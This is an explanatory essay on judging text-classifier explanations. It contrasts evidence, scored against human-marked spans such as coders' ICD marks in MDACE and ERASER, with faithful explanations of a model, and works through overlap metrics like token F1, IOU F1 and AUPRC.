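# Scoring Evidence Against Human-Marked Spans and Explanations Against the Model

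## Supporting a conclusion and causing a prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document one or more labels from a fixed list. Many classifiers also highlight a few words for each label. A reader can take the highlighted words as the text that supports the label, which could be shown to somebody who doubts it, or as the text that caused the program to predict the label. These are often the same text, so the two readings are easy to confuse, but a highlight can be correct under one and wrong under the other.

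Medical coding shows the difference well, because coders work from a written rulebook. Hospitals translate each patient's notes into standard codes, largely for billing, and the best-known set of codes is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Take this invented note:

> 71-year-old woman, admitted with pneumonia. Past history: HTN, osteoarthritis. Home medications: lisinopril, acetaminophen.

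A classifier correctly assigns a note the code I10, which stands for essential (primary) hypertension, the ordinary kind of high blood pressure. A professional coder looking for text that supports the code marks "HTN", the usual abbreviation for hypertension. But the classifier relied on "lisinopril", a drug that doctors often prescribe for high blood pressure. For example, it might give I10 a probability of 0.94 on the full note, 0.93 with only "HTN" deleted, and 0.12 with only "lisinopril" deleted.

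The coding rules don't allow the coder to mark the drug instead. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes the official American guidelines, and its *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026) base a diagnosis code on the provider's statement that the patient has the condition. That statement is enough, regardless of the clinical grounds for it. "HTN" in the past history is such a statement, but a drug name or a string of high blood-pressure readings is not. Primary Care Coding Alert's *Medication Might Not Indicate Diagnosis*, an advice column for coders, explains that a coder can't infer anxiety from a Valium prescription, since many family doctors prescribe Valium for back spasms. Lisinopril is ambiguous in the same way because doctors also prescribe it for heart failure.

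For this classifier, "HTN" is right as evidence but wrong as an explanation, and "lisinopril" is wrong as evidence but right as an explanation. For a second classifier that also assigns I10 but relied on "HTN", "HTN" is right as both and "lisinopril" is wrong as both.

| | Right as an explanation | Wrong as an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right as evidence** | "HTN", for the classifier that relied on "HTN" | "HTN", for the classifier that relied on "lisinopril" |
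| **Wrong as evidence** | "lisinopril", for the classifier that relied on "lisinopril" | "osteoarthritis", for either classifier |

In the top row the note, the code and the highlight are identical, and only the classifier differs. Scoring the highlight against the coder's mark therefore gives both cells full marks. But if the next patient takes lisinopril for heart failure and has normal blood pressure, the classifier that relied on the drug will probably give her I10 too, and a highlight reading "HTN" on the earlier note would have given nobody a reason to expect it. An insurance auditor, by contrast, wants to know whether the note supports the code, and highlighting "lisinopril" doesn't help with that, however accurately it describes the classifier.

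### From tokens to highlights

Evidence is text that supports a conclusion under the rules of the task, regardless of which system, if any, drew the conclusion. In the example, "HTN" is evidence for I10. An explanation is a claim about why a particular model produced a particular output, such as "the classifier chose I10 because of the word lisinopril." A rationale is a selected set of words or sentences. People offer rationales as evidence, as explanations, or as both, so the word "rationale" alone doesn't make clear whether the selection is meant to support the conclusion or explain the model's output.

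Ground truth is a reference answer, fixed independently of the method under test, that is used to check the method's output. The coder's mark can serve as ground truth for evidence because the coder needs only the note and the rulebook to make it. No comparable reference answer is available for explanations, because reading the note does not reveal what happened inside the classifier.

A text classifier splits a document into tokens, which are whole words or fragments such as the "pirin" in "aspirin". It converts each token into a list of numbers and runs those lists through layers of arithmetic whose settings were learned from many notes with known codes. The last layer outputs an estimated probability that each code applies, and the system assigns every code whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

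An attribution method takes a trained classifier, one document and one code, and scores each token by its importance to the probability the classifier gives that code. One method deletes the token and records how much the probability changes. Another calculates how steeply the probability changes when the numbers that represent the token change slightly. Highlighting the tokens that score above a cut-off produces something that looks just like a coder's marking.

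Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also lists other ways to get the scores: local surrogates such as LIME, which fit a simple model to the classifier's outputs around one document; Shapley methods, which calculate what a token adds to many combinations of the other tokens; and the classifier's own attention weights. Two of these procedures can give different scores for the same classifier and the same note. It therefore helps to follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and treat a highlight from an attribution method as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision, since that claim can be false.

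### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a text generator added to a classifier and trained on explanations written by humans. The generator learns to write explanations like those people write, but nothing in that training ties them to how the classifier works.

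They also imagine a more extreme case, in which a system highlights random content words when the classifier's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the content-word highlights more convincing, trust those outputs more, and do better at their task. Yet the highlights don't show which tokens the classifier relied on, so even a measured improvement in people's decisions is not evidence of faithfulness.

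Whether this matters depends on what the reader takes the explanation to be. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Readers can easily form that belief from a highlight. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate the causal chain behind a model's decision from the human behaviour that people read into its highlights. Someone who sees "HTN" highlighted will naturally picture the classifier working as a coder does, finding the diagnosis and then looking up its code.

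Text can be plausible as evidence without being correct. A doctor might well find "lisinopril" a convincing reason to suspect high blood pressure, although the coding rules reject it. Researchers often blur this distinction by measuring plausibility with an overlap score, which is any measure of agreement between the selected text and human-marked spans (the stretches of text that annotators marked as evidence for a label). Sun calls such agreement a proxy for plausibility, which seems accurate.

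Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, observe that standard F-scores are adequate for measuring overlap with human highlights, but that faithfulness has no ground truth to compare with. The task's ground truth can't fill this gap. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, under which a correct argument for the answer doesn't depend on any model's decision process, so giving such an argument is different from describing that process. In the top right cell of the table, for example, "HTN" is the correct argument for I10 but misdescribes the classifier.

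### Why the two questions became entangled

Part of the reason is that a coder's marking and an attribution method's output are both highlighted text, so anybody can count the matching tokens. The numbers inside a classifier can't be compared with a coder's marking as easily.

The word "rationale" has changed meaning. In early work on learning from annotators' rationales, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) trace back to 2007 in *ERASER*, a rationale was something a person had marked. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used the word for something a model selects: short, coherent pieces of the input that suffice for making the same prediction. Their system gets no human rationales during training, yet they evaluated it against manually annotated test cases. By the time of *ERASER*, the word covered both meanings. DeYoung and colleagues describe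 human rationales as "supporting evidence", and they also ask how far a model's rationales influenced its predictions.

Other names have not made the distinction clearer. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) found "highlights", "extractive rationales" and, in fact-checking, "evidence" used for much the same object.

The datasets overlap as well. ERASER is a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues assembled from seven existing datasets, including FEVER, where the task is to decide whether source texts support or refute a claim, and MultiRC, a set of reading questions. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the sentence markings in MultiRC were originally made to check that each question needed several sentences to answer, not to explain a model. They describe the human explanations in these datasets as justifications of the true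 label. Researchers use them to give models extra training signal, to train models that explain themselves, and to judge the explanations that models produce. A single marking of "HTN" could serve all three purposes, although the coder who made it was answering only the question about evidence.

DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with human rationales measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on the text, and they score faithfulness separately. The problem is that the easy comparison with human rationales uses the same data and goes by the same name as the difficult test of faithfulness.

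Two papers on medical coding mix these ideas. In *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) released hospital records in which professional coders had marked the text supporting each billing code. They call the task "evidence/rationale extraction" and offer the data both for scoring evidence extraction and for judging how interpretable a model is. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) later studied those marks in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, and state in a footnote that they use "evidence" and "explanation" interchangeably. For I10, the code for hypertension, they counted 133 marked spans but only eight distinct strings, among them "hypertension", "HTN" and "hypertensive".

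Beckh and colleagues obtained less tidy highlights from trained coding models. An attribution method sometimes picked out "ACE", as in ACE inhibitors, the drug family that includes lisinopril, alongside "hypertension". It also picked out "acyclovir", an antiviral, alongside "shingles". Beckh and colleagues doubt that drugs count as evidence, reasoning that the link may be a spurious correlation and that a drug given after the diagnosis has no explanatory power.

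This agrees with the coding rules as a judgement about evidence, but it doesn't follow as a judgement about the model. The order of events in the hospital has no bearing on which tokens raised the probability of a code, and a faithful explanation ought to reveal any spurious correlation the model relies on. The highlight doesn't establish that the models relied on "ACE", since it is only the output of an attribution method, which may be wrong. Overlap with the coders' marks can't establish this either, because a method that highlights the drug loses points whether or not the models relied on it.

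Human marks can also influence a highlight before anyone scores it. Beckh and colleagues note that they trained one of their models without annotated evidence but used annotated evidence to set the cut-off that turns its attribution scores into highlighted words. The length of the "explanation" therefore depends partly on how much text coders tend to mark.

Researchers disagree about what to check a highlight against once somebody offers it as an explanation, and there are four main views.

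- Human-marked spans can serve as the ground truth, so that a method does well to the extent that it selects the text which qualified people marked, the comparison that Cheng and colleagues built their dataset to allow.
- Only the model can put an explanation to the test, and human judgement and human-provided labels should have no part in measuring faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg hold.
- Researchers should plant a known reason in the data or the model and check explanations against that, an approach which DFKI, a German AI research centre, distinguishes from comparison with human annotation in its catalogue of explanation metrics.
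- Faithfulness has no single correct measure, because, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out, existing measures can prefer opposite explanations of the same output.

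## The case for treating human-marked spans as ground truth

Whether a piece of text is evidence depends on the text, the conclusion and the rules of the task. If the coding rules let coders infer diagnoses from prescriptions, "lisinopril" as well as "HTN" might count as evidence for I10, though the note would be the same. But swapping one classifier for another does not change what counts as evidence, because the classifier is not one of those three factors.

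People who know the rules can mark a document before anyone builds the system to be tested. When two of them disagree, they can reread the document, look up the rule and ask a supervisor. The marks they agree on then serve as the same ground truth for every system, whether it is a neural network, a list of search terms or a trainee coder.

Agreement with human-marked spans is also the right thing to check for many users. A hospital coder looking at a suggested code has to decide whether the record justifies it. Cheng and colleagues point out that software for coders has to supply text supporting the billing codes. Before their dataset, MDACE, researchers could only show a few extracts that looked reasonable, which was slow and made methods very hard to compare.

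Fact-checkers are in a similar position. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, argue that a whole document is usually too coarse to persuade a reader. They cite earlier work in which people judged a short, well-chosen span faster than a longer text and no less accurately. Neither the coder nor the fact-checker needs to know why the software picked a span. Even if it picked the right sentence for a bad reason, the sentence still supports the claim, and the reader can confirm that by reading it.

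### From training hints to a benchmark

Researchers originally collected these marks to train classifiers, not to test them. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted classifiers to learn from fewer examples. The classifiers had to decide whether a movie review was positive or negative overall. One of the researchers highlighted the phrases that justified each label in 1,800 reviews, with an average of between eight and nine phrases per review.

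For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and they trained the classifier to be less sure about the copy. Write *w* for the weights that the classifier learns, *x* for a positive review and *v* for the copy. The classifier's score for the review is *w · x*, and the extra training condition is

*w · x − w · v ≥ μ*

where *μ* is a margin that the researchers tune. (For negative reviews the signs flip, and the classifier can violate the condition at a cost.) With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

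The annotator needed no knowledge of the classifier's features, and the guidelines told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything. Four people who marked a smaller sample followed this advice very differently, averaging from 5 to 11 phrases per review. About 80% of the phrases from the most sparing annotator overlapped with a phrase from the most thorough one, but only about 40% of the thorough annotator's phrases overlapped with the sparing one's. So a lot of the disagreement was about how much to mark rather than which text counted.

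In four cases, one annotator marked a passage as a reason to see the film and another marked part of the same passage as a reason not to. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". The guidelines defined a positive rationale as words that would tell someone to see the movie, and two careful readers can apply that definition and reach opposite answers.

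By the time DeYoung and colleagues assembled the ERASER benchmark, marks like these had become test answers. For six of its seven datasets they report how well annotators agreed, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

Here *p_o* is the fraction of tokens on which the two annotators made the same choice, and *p_e* is the fraction expected if each had marked as many tokens as they did, but at random. Correcting for chance matters because annotators leave most tokens unmarked. Suppose two people each mark 10 tokens in a 100-token note, with none in common. They still agree on the 80 tokens that neither marked, so *p_o* is 0.80. But chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. If they share 8 of their 10 tokens, *p_o* rises to 0.96 and kappa to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement.

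| Dataset | What the marked text supports | Kappa | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | A verdict that a claim is true or false | 0.85 | 24 |
| e-SNLI | A verdict that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 0.74 | 9,807 |
| MultiRC | A verdict on a proposed answer to a reading question | 0.73 | 99 |
| Movie Reviews | A positive or negative label | 0.71 | 96 |
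| CoS-E | An answer to a multiple-choice question about common sense | 0.62 | 100 |
| BoolQ | A yes or no answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage | 0.62 | 199 |
| Evidence Inference | A verdict on whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome in a trial | Not measured | – |

DeYoung and colleagues describe this agreement as substantial or better, but there are reasons to discount the figures somewhat. For BoolQ, the movie reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote. That vote includes the annotator's own, which tends to raise kappa above what two annotators would get if compared with each other. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the team marked a sample and compared their marks with the existing ones. For Evidence Inference, they hired medical professionals and expected high agreement, but only one person marked each document.

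Some of the agreement also comes from convention. When two sentences in e-SNLI contradict each other, annotators have to mark at least one word in each. When the pair is neutral, they can mark words only in the second sentence. That's a legitimate rule for deciding what counts as evidence, but a classifier labeling the same pair can use any word in either sentence.

### What professional coders marked

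MDACE is a harder test because the annotators had to choose among tens of thousands of codes and the average hospital admission had about 19,000 tokens of notes. Cheng and colleagues hired two teams of two professional coders each. The Inpatient team, which codes hospital stays, did sufficient annotation for 302 admissions, marking only enough text to justify each code, as coders normally do. The Profee team, which codes professional fees (the bills for a provider's own work), did complete annotation, marking all the evidence it could find. This took much longer, so the team covered only 52 of the 302 admissions. The Inpatient coders marked about 1.2 spans per code and the Profee coders about 3.4.

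Before the main annotation work, the two coders on each team independently marked the same three charts. Cheng and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows several codes on one span. Alpha was 0.53 for the Inpatient pair and 0.24 for the Profee pair. The coders then reviewed each other's marks, and a supervisor settled any remaining disagreements. Afterwards, alpha was 0.97 and 0.96, respectively.

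The later figures show that the coders could settle their differences, but they do not show that two coders would match this closely on a fresh chart. Still, the reasons for the initial disagreement are encouraging for the view that evidence has a ground truth. For I46.9, a code for cardiac arrest, one coder marked "Asystole" in the discharge summary and the other marked "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note, and both were right. Elsewhere, one coder recorded optional codes for symptoms or external causes and the other skipped them. An inexperienced Profee coder gave a nerve palsy the wrong code, which the pair corrected after discussion. Cheng and colleagues also describe many cases where one coder missed a span and both agreed during adjudication that it belonged. A supervisor's authority might explain some of the convergence, but most of these disagreements look like oversights that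 a second reader could catch.

The marks do depend on which coding rules and documents the coders used. The MDACE coders reproduced only 45% of the codes that the hospital had assigned to the Inpatient admissions. Over a third of the admissions lacked operative notes, without which the coders couldn't assign procedure codes. Cheng and colleagues suspect that changes in the coding guidelines explain some of the remaining discrepancy, but they had no way to check.

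The two teams annotated some of the same notes, so the dataset allows a direct test of the human-marked spans. If the complete annotation contains all the evidence for a code, the sufficient annotation for that code should fall inside it. Beckh and colleagues tested this on the 118 notes that both teams had marked. The teams had 331 codes in common, and the sufficient evidence was a subset of the complete evidence for only 55 of them, or one in six. Beckh and colleagues had expected different coding rules to cause some mismatch, but not this much.

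This result looks terrible for the key, but it may understate the agreement, because they say they calculated a "strict subset", which in the usual mathematical sense excludes identical sets. If a note mentions a condition once and both teams mark that mention, they agree perfectly, but the code would not count among the 55. This could be common, because the Inpatient coders marked barely more than one span per code. Small differences in where a span starts could also matter. Cheng and colleagues found that coders highlighted only "effusions" where the correct evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions".

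So the other 276 codes are probably a mix of identical marks, trivial wording differences and real omissions, in unknown proportions. Some must be real omissions, because Cheng and colleagues concede that the Profee coders might have found only most of the evidence in the longest records.

It is reasonable to trust human marks more as a guide to what is evidence than to what isn't. A mark on "HTN" means that a professional judged it to support the code. If a second "HTN" three pages later is unmarked, the coder may only have moved on already. A strict comparison will still penalize a system for highlighting the second mention, even though the system has made no mistake.

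### Repairing the key

One obvious fix for unmarked evidence is to ask annotators to mark all of it, as DeYoung and colleagues did for parts of ERASER. In the validation data, exhaustive annotation raised the marked share of the text from 7.5% to 19.1% for movie reviews and from 1.4% to 4.5% for Evidence Inference. The documents in each comparison weren't exactly the same, but the gaps are big enough to suggest that the original annotations missed more than half of the valid evidence. The medical professionals who annotated Evidence Inference took an average of 31 minutes per document, at a cost of about $13. MDACE also shows that annotators can miss evidence even when asked to mark all of it.

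Another problem is that a text may contain several sets of evidence, each sufficient by itself. Suppose a note says "HTN" in the history and "hypertensive" in the assessment. If the reference answer contains only "HTN", a system that finds "hypertensive" gets no credit. One solution is to keep several reference answers and score the system against the one that fits best. Merging them into one large answer doesn't work as well, because when each set has several pieces, a system could get credit for selecting half of one set and half of another, even if the two halves together aren't sufficient evidence.

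Jarolím and colleagues kept two reference answers for each of 186 claims in Czech or Slovak, each paired with a relevant text. The annotators came from a pool of eight non-experts. Their agreement averaged only 48 on token F1, which runs from 0 for no shared words to 100 for identical selections. Two language models scored higher, at 55 and 56, against one of the two sets of annotations.

These scores don't show that the models are better than people at finding evidence. They leave out every case where a model failed to copy its evidence exactly from the text. All of the models also agreed more with the annotations made in one software tool than with those made in the other, which suggests that the tool, or the way people used it, affected the annotations. When two sets of human annotations differ this much, a high score against one of them may show that a model shares an annotator's habits.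 The instructions probably added to the disagreement, since they asked for the minimal text that supports or refutes the claim and also for the part that most convinced the annotator, which isn't always enough to support or refute the claim.

The kind of expert adjudication Cheng and colleagues used is the natural remedy here, but it requires a rule to appeal to. A supervisor can tell a coder that a symptom code doesn't belong next to a definite diagnosis, but it's less clear what a supervisor could say to two people who disagree about whether "numerous flaws" should put someone off a film.

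Lastly, some spans don't support a code on their own. For Z87.891, a personal history of nicotine dependence, Beckh and colleagues found the marked phrase "in the distant past", which supports the code only together with nearby words saying that the patient smoked. They suggest that a link to another span may be missing, or that the coder didn't mark enough. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation tool couldn't join separate stretches of text into one piece of evidence. The problem is storing evidence as isolated spans, and a key that groups spans together would fix it. It gives no reason to doubt that the note as a whole supports the code.

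The replies seem good enough where the task has written rules and somebody can pay experts to apply them. The resulting answer key will have gaps, but people can find them by rereading the documents and can agree on what would fill them. For tasks with looser rules, an overlap score partly measures agreement with particular annotators.

### From evidence to "ground-truth explanations"

Some researchers go further and treat the same spans as the correct explanations of a model's output. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark whose annotators highlighted text that could justify their decisions, and write that these highlights "could serve as the ground-truth explanations". Beckh and colleagues ask how well model explanations match "ground truth explanations", meaning the coders' marks. The practice isn't new. *A Survey of the State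 of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers and found that 12 compared explanations with some kind of ground truth, although not always with highlighted spans.

Yang and colleagues make their remark in a discussion of plausibility, which they define separately from faithfulness. In that context, a "ground-truth explanation" is just text that people would accept as a justification. But the phrase is misleading because it suggests that a highlight matching this text describes the model correctly, when the annotators were justifying their own decisions. Beckh and colleagues similarly move between questions about evidence and questions about the model. They describe research on explainable coding as asking why a code applies to a clinical text, which is a question about evidence, but they describe attribution methods as identifying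 which parts of the input are decisive for the model's output.

Danilevsky and colleagues warn that there may be "alternative valid explanations". The safeguards they report are using several annotators, publishing their agreement, and scoring both words and phrases. These all make the marked spans a better record of what people consider good support, but none involves looking at a model.

To get from a coder's mark to a claim about a classifier, the argument has to run roughly like this:

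1. The coder marked "HTN" as the text that supports I10.
2. The classifier assigned I10.
3. The classifier relied on the text that the coder marked.
4. Therefore "HTN" is the correct explanation of the classifier's output.

The first step comes from the annotation and the second from the model's output. The third is an extra premise, that the model reasons as the annotator does. For the classifier that relied on "lisinopril", this premise is false even though the first two steps are true.

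Experiments by Zaidan and colleagues are evidence against one defense of the premise, that an accurate model must have picked up on the same things as the experts. They trained one classifier on reviews with the marked phrases deleted and another on the marked phrases alone. Both did worse than a classifier trained on whole reviews, so the marked phrases mattered. But the classifier trained only on those phrases did worse than the one trained without them. It had far less text to learn from, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of text, though it does show that the unmarked text contained plenty of useful information. Ordinary training gives a classifier no reason to ignore that information.

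Their classifier also couldn't have reasoned as the annotator did. It represented each review only by which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks occurred in it, not by their order or number. If "enchanting" appears twice in a review and the annotator marks only one of them, the classifier can't represent the difference. Newer models take account of word order, so they don't have this particular mismatch, but it shows that the premise can be true of one model and false of another while the human marks stay the same.

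A better defence is that researchers can train a model to make the premise true. The condition that Zaidan and colleagues added was a step towards this. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) then modelled how an annotator who knows the right weights would choose which phrases to mark, so that the marks could help recover the weights. Cheng and colleagues tried something similar on MDACE, with a training penalty that pulled the classifier's attention weights towards the coders' marks.

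Training of this kind probably makes the premise more likely to hold. But the condition from 2007 requires only that deleting a marked phrase lower the score by some margin, and doesn't limit how much the rest of the review can contribute. In the MDACE experiment, token F1 between the model's highlights and the coders' marks rose from 32.0 to 36.8, while F1 for assigning codes barely changed, from 58.3 to 58.1. A model that now relies on the coders' evidence could produce these results, but so could one that still relies largely on something else.

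Distinguishing between these possibilities and establishing the third step both require a way to find out what the model relied on. Anyone who has one can check an explanation directly against the model, without the coders' marks.

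## How overlap with human-marked spans is scored

Overlap scores depend only on which tokens the system selected and which tokens people marked, not on the classifier. That is fine for scoring evidence, but there are several formulas, and the same system can score well under one and poorly under another.

### One marked span and four predictions

Take this invented sentence, the first in a patient's note, and count each word as one token:

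> The patient also has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and takes daily inhalers.

A coder marked tokens 5 to 8 of a note, "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", as the evidence for that diagnosis. The same words appear again as tokens 45 to 48, which the coder left unmarked. Four systems each select one stretch of text. System A selects tokens 6 to 9 ("obstructive pulmonary disease and"), B selects the whole sentence, C selects only "obstructive", and D selects the second mention.

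Exact match gives a score of 1 if the selected tokens are the marked tokens and 0 otherwise. All four systems get 0. DeYoung and colleagues think this is probably too harsh, because one extra token reduces the score to 0 but usually doesn't change the meaning. Longer spans are affected most. Cheng and colleagues examined 50 outputs from a model trained on MDACE, their set of hospital records with coders' marks. The model had exactly matched 30 of the 33 single-token spans but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. It often found only part of a longer span, such as "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease".

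Token-level scores give credit for partial overlap. Write *S* for the set of selected tokens, *H* for the set of human-marked tokens, and |*S*| for the number of tokens in *S*. Then

*precision = |S ∩ H| / |S|*

*recall = |S ∩ H| / |H|*

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|S ∩ H| / (|S| + |H|)*

Precision is the fraction of the selected text that humans marked, so a system can get a perfect score by selecting just one marked word. Recall is the fraction of the marked text that the system selected, which is perfect if it selects everything. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

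Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

*IOU = |S ∩ H| / |S ∪ H|*

Intersection over union is high when the selected text covers most of the marked text and includes little else. DeYoung and colleagues borrowed it from computer vision, where researchers use it to compare boxes drawn around objects in a picture.

| System | Selected tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 | IOU | IOU above 0.5? |
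|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 1 to 12 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | No |
| C | 6 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | No |
| D | 45 to 48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |

For any one pair of sets, F1 and IOU contain the same information, since *F1 = 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU)*. They rank predictions in the same order, and an IOU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

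A coder might not rank the systems in this order. System B shows the coder all of the evidence with some extra text, while C shows a word that could just as well come from "obstructive sleep apnea", yet their scores are close. D's selection scores zero even though it supports the code as well as the marked text does.

### IOU F1

A document usually has several marked spans, and a system may select several stretches of text. DeYoung and colleagues count a selected span as a match if its IOU with any marked span is more than 0.5. IOU F1 then combines two proportions in the same way as token F1:

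*span precision = selected spans that match / all selected spans*

*span recall = marked spans that have a match / all marked spans*

This gives credit for finding the right spans in roughly the right places, without penalizing small boundary errors. In the example, A scores 1 and the other three score 0. Near the threshold, however, a single word can change the score. If A had been one word longer, ending at token 10, its IOU would have been exactly 0.5 and its score would have dropped from 1 to 0.

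The threshold allows more error on longer marked spans. Spans in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, average about 110 tokens, so a system could miss 54 of them and still pass. Spans in MDACE average about two tokens. A system that finds only one token of a two-token span has an IOU of 0.5 and fails, as does a system that adds one extra token to a one-token span such as "HTN". IOU F1 therefore isn't much more lenient than exact match on medical coding data.

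Researchers also use the name "IOU F1" for different calculations. Suppose a system selects both A's and D's text. Under DeYoung and colleagues' definition, one of the two selected spans matches the only marked span, so the system scores 0.67. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) drops the threshold. It calculates precision by averaging the best IOU for each selected span (0.30) and recall by averaging the best IOU for each marked span (0.60), which gives an F1 of 0.40. The appendix of *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU) to all the selected and marked tokens at once, which is the same as token F1 and gives 0.50.

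Muscato and colleagues probably didn't use that formula for their results. Their main text describes a 50% threshold, and for one model they report an IOU F1 of 0.120 and a token F1 of 0.411. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, also uses the threshold. Still, readers can't safely compare IOU F1 figures from two papers without checking how each calculated them.

### Scoring a ranking instead of a selection

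Attribution methods give every token a score, and the formulas so far apply only once somebody has picked a cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids that choice. To calculate it, researchers start with a cut-off so high that only the top-scoring token gets through, then lower it step by step and record precision and recall each time. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) summarizes the curve by average precision:

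*AP = Σ (R_n − R_{n−1}) × P_n*

where *P_n* and *R_n* are the precision and recall at the *n*th cut-off. Suppose a method ranks the words of the example sentence as "obstructive", "inhalers", "disease", "pulmonary", "chronic", and then the rest. Recall goes up by a quarter at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 5, where precision is 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, so average precision is 0.80. The measure rewards ranking marked tokens above unmarked ones and takes no account of how far apart their scores are.

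Some papers report the area under a different curve, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen marked token ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* warns that the score can look too high when annotators mark only a small part of the text. In a 1,000-token note with four marked tokens, for example, a method might rank 50 unmarked tokens above all four. A coder working down that ranking would read 50 irrelevant words before reaching a useful one, but the ROC area would still be 0.95, while the average precision would be about 0.05.

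AUPRC can also disagree with scores based on a selection, such as IOU F1. Muscato and colleagues trained hate-speech classifiers on social media posts in which annotators had marked the words behind their judgements. One type of model had an IOU F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745 when trained on the words that most annotators marked. When the same type of model was trained on the words that any annotator marked, IOU F1 rose to 0.495 and AUPRC fell to 0.239. Across the ten or so configurations on this English dataset, the correlation between the two scores was 0.01. Part of the disagreement may come from the reference answers, because their AUPRC accounts for how many annotators marked each word. On a second dataset, of Portuguese comments, the correlation was 0.35.

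### Choices that move a score

Token F1 depends on how many of the top-ranked words are selected. With the ranking above, selecting the top word gives a token F1 of 0.40, the top two 0.33, the top four 0.75 and the top five 0.89. Cheng and colleagues choose the cut-off that gives the best token F1 on a separate set of annotated records. When DeYoung and colleagues need a selection of fixed size, they take the average number of tokens that people marked in that dataset. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* averages over 19 selections, and also reports a version that selects exactly as many tokens as the annotators marked in each document. That version uses part of the human annotation, which would not be available for a new note.

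**Tokens or sentences.** Scoring by sentence instead of by token can change both the scores and which system comes first. If a sentence counts as marked when it contains a marked token, and as selected when it contains a selected one, systems A, B and C all get a perfect score, while D still gets zero. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared programs that detect unsupported statements in text written by language models. Its marked spans are errors rather than evidence, but the scoring problem is the same. A detector fine-tuned on part of the benchmark's source data beat a prompted GPT-5-mini by 0.518 to 0.498 on tokens, but lost to it by 0.638 to 0.691 on sentences.

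Researchers who score by sentence must also decide how many marked sentences a system has to find. Yang, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Surpassing GPT-4 Medical Coding with a Two-Stage Approach*, converted some of the MDACE marks to sentences and gave credit for a code if a system found at least one of them. Their system, which returns a single sentence per code, got an F1 of 0.713. GPT-4, which processed each note in segments, got 0.123 because it selected far too much. But when the task was to find all the marked sentences, GPT-4 did better.

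**Averaging.** If a system finds the only marked span in one document and misses all nine in another, its recall is 50% when averaged over documents and 10% when the spans are pooled. Huang and Lane give six tasks equal weight, although summarization supplies 56% of their examples. LettuceDetect, another fine-tuned detector, comes third on tokens under this weighting, with 0.482. Weighting the same published task scores by the number of examples moves it up to first, with about 0.56, ahead of the equal-weight winner at 0.53 and GPT-5-mini at 0.50. Equal weighting is a choice about priorities, and it makes sense for someone who cares about all six tasks.

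Cheng and colleagues score the highlights for every code in the reference answer, including codes the model didn't assign. Beckh and colleagues do the same in their later study of MDACE, where the better of their two models had assigned the right code in only 374 of 586 cases. This is reasonable for testing whether a method can find evidence for a given code. It makes less sense if the highlight is supposed to explain why the model assigned the code, because in the other 212 cases the model didn't assign it. Highlights for wrongly assigned codes go unscored because those codes have no marked spans, although these may be the highlights a coder most needs to inspect.

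If a method ranks tokens at random, the proportion of selected tokens that are marked should be about the same at any cut-off as in the whole text. Its AUPRC should therefore be close to the share of marked tokens. On Evidence Inference, the dataset of clinical trial reports, people marked about 1.4% of the text, and DeYoung and colleagues found that random scores gave an AUPRC of 0.014.

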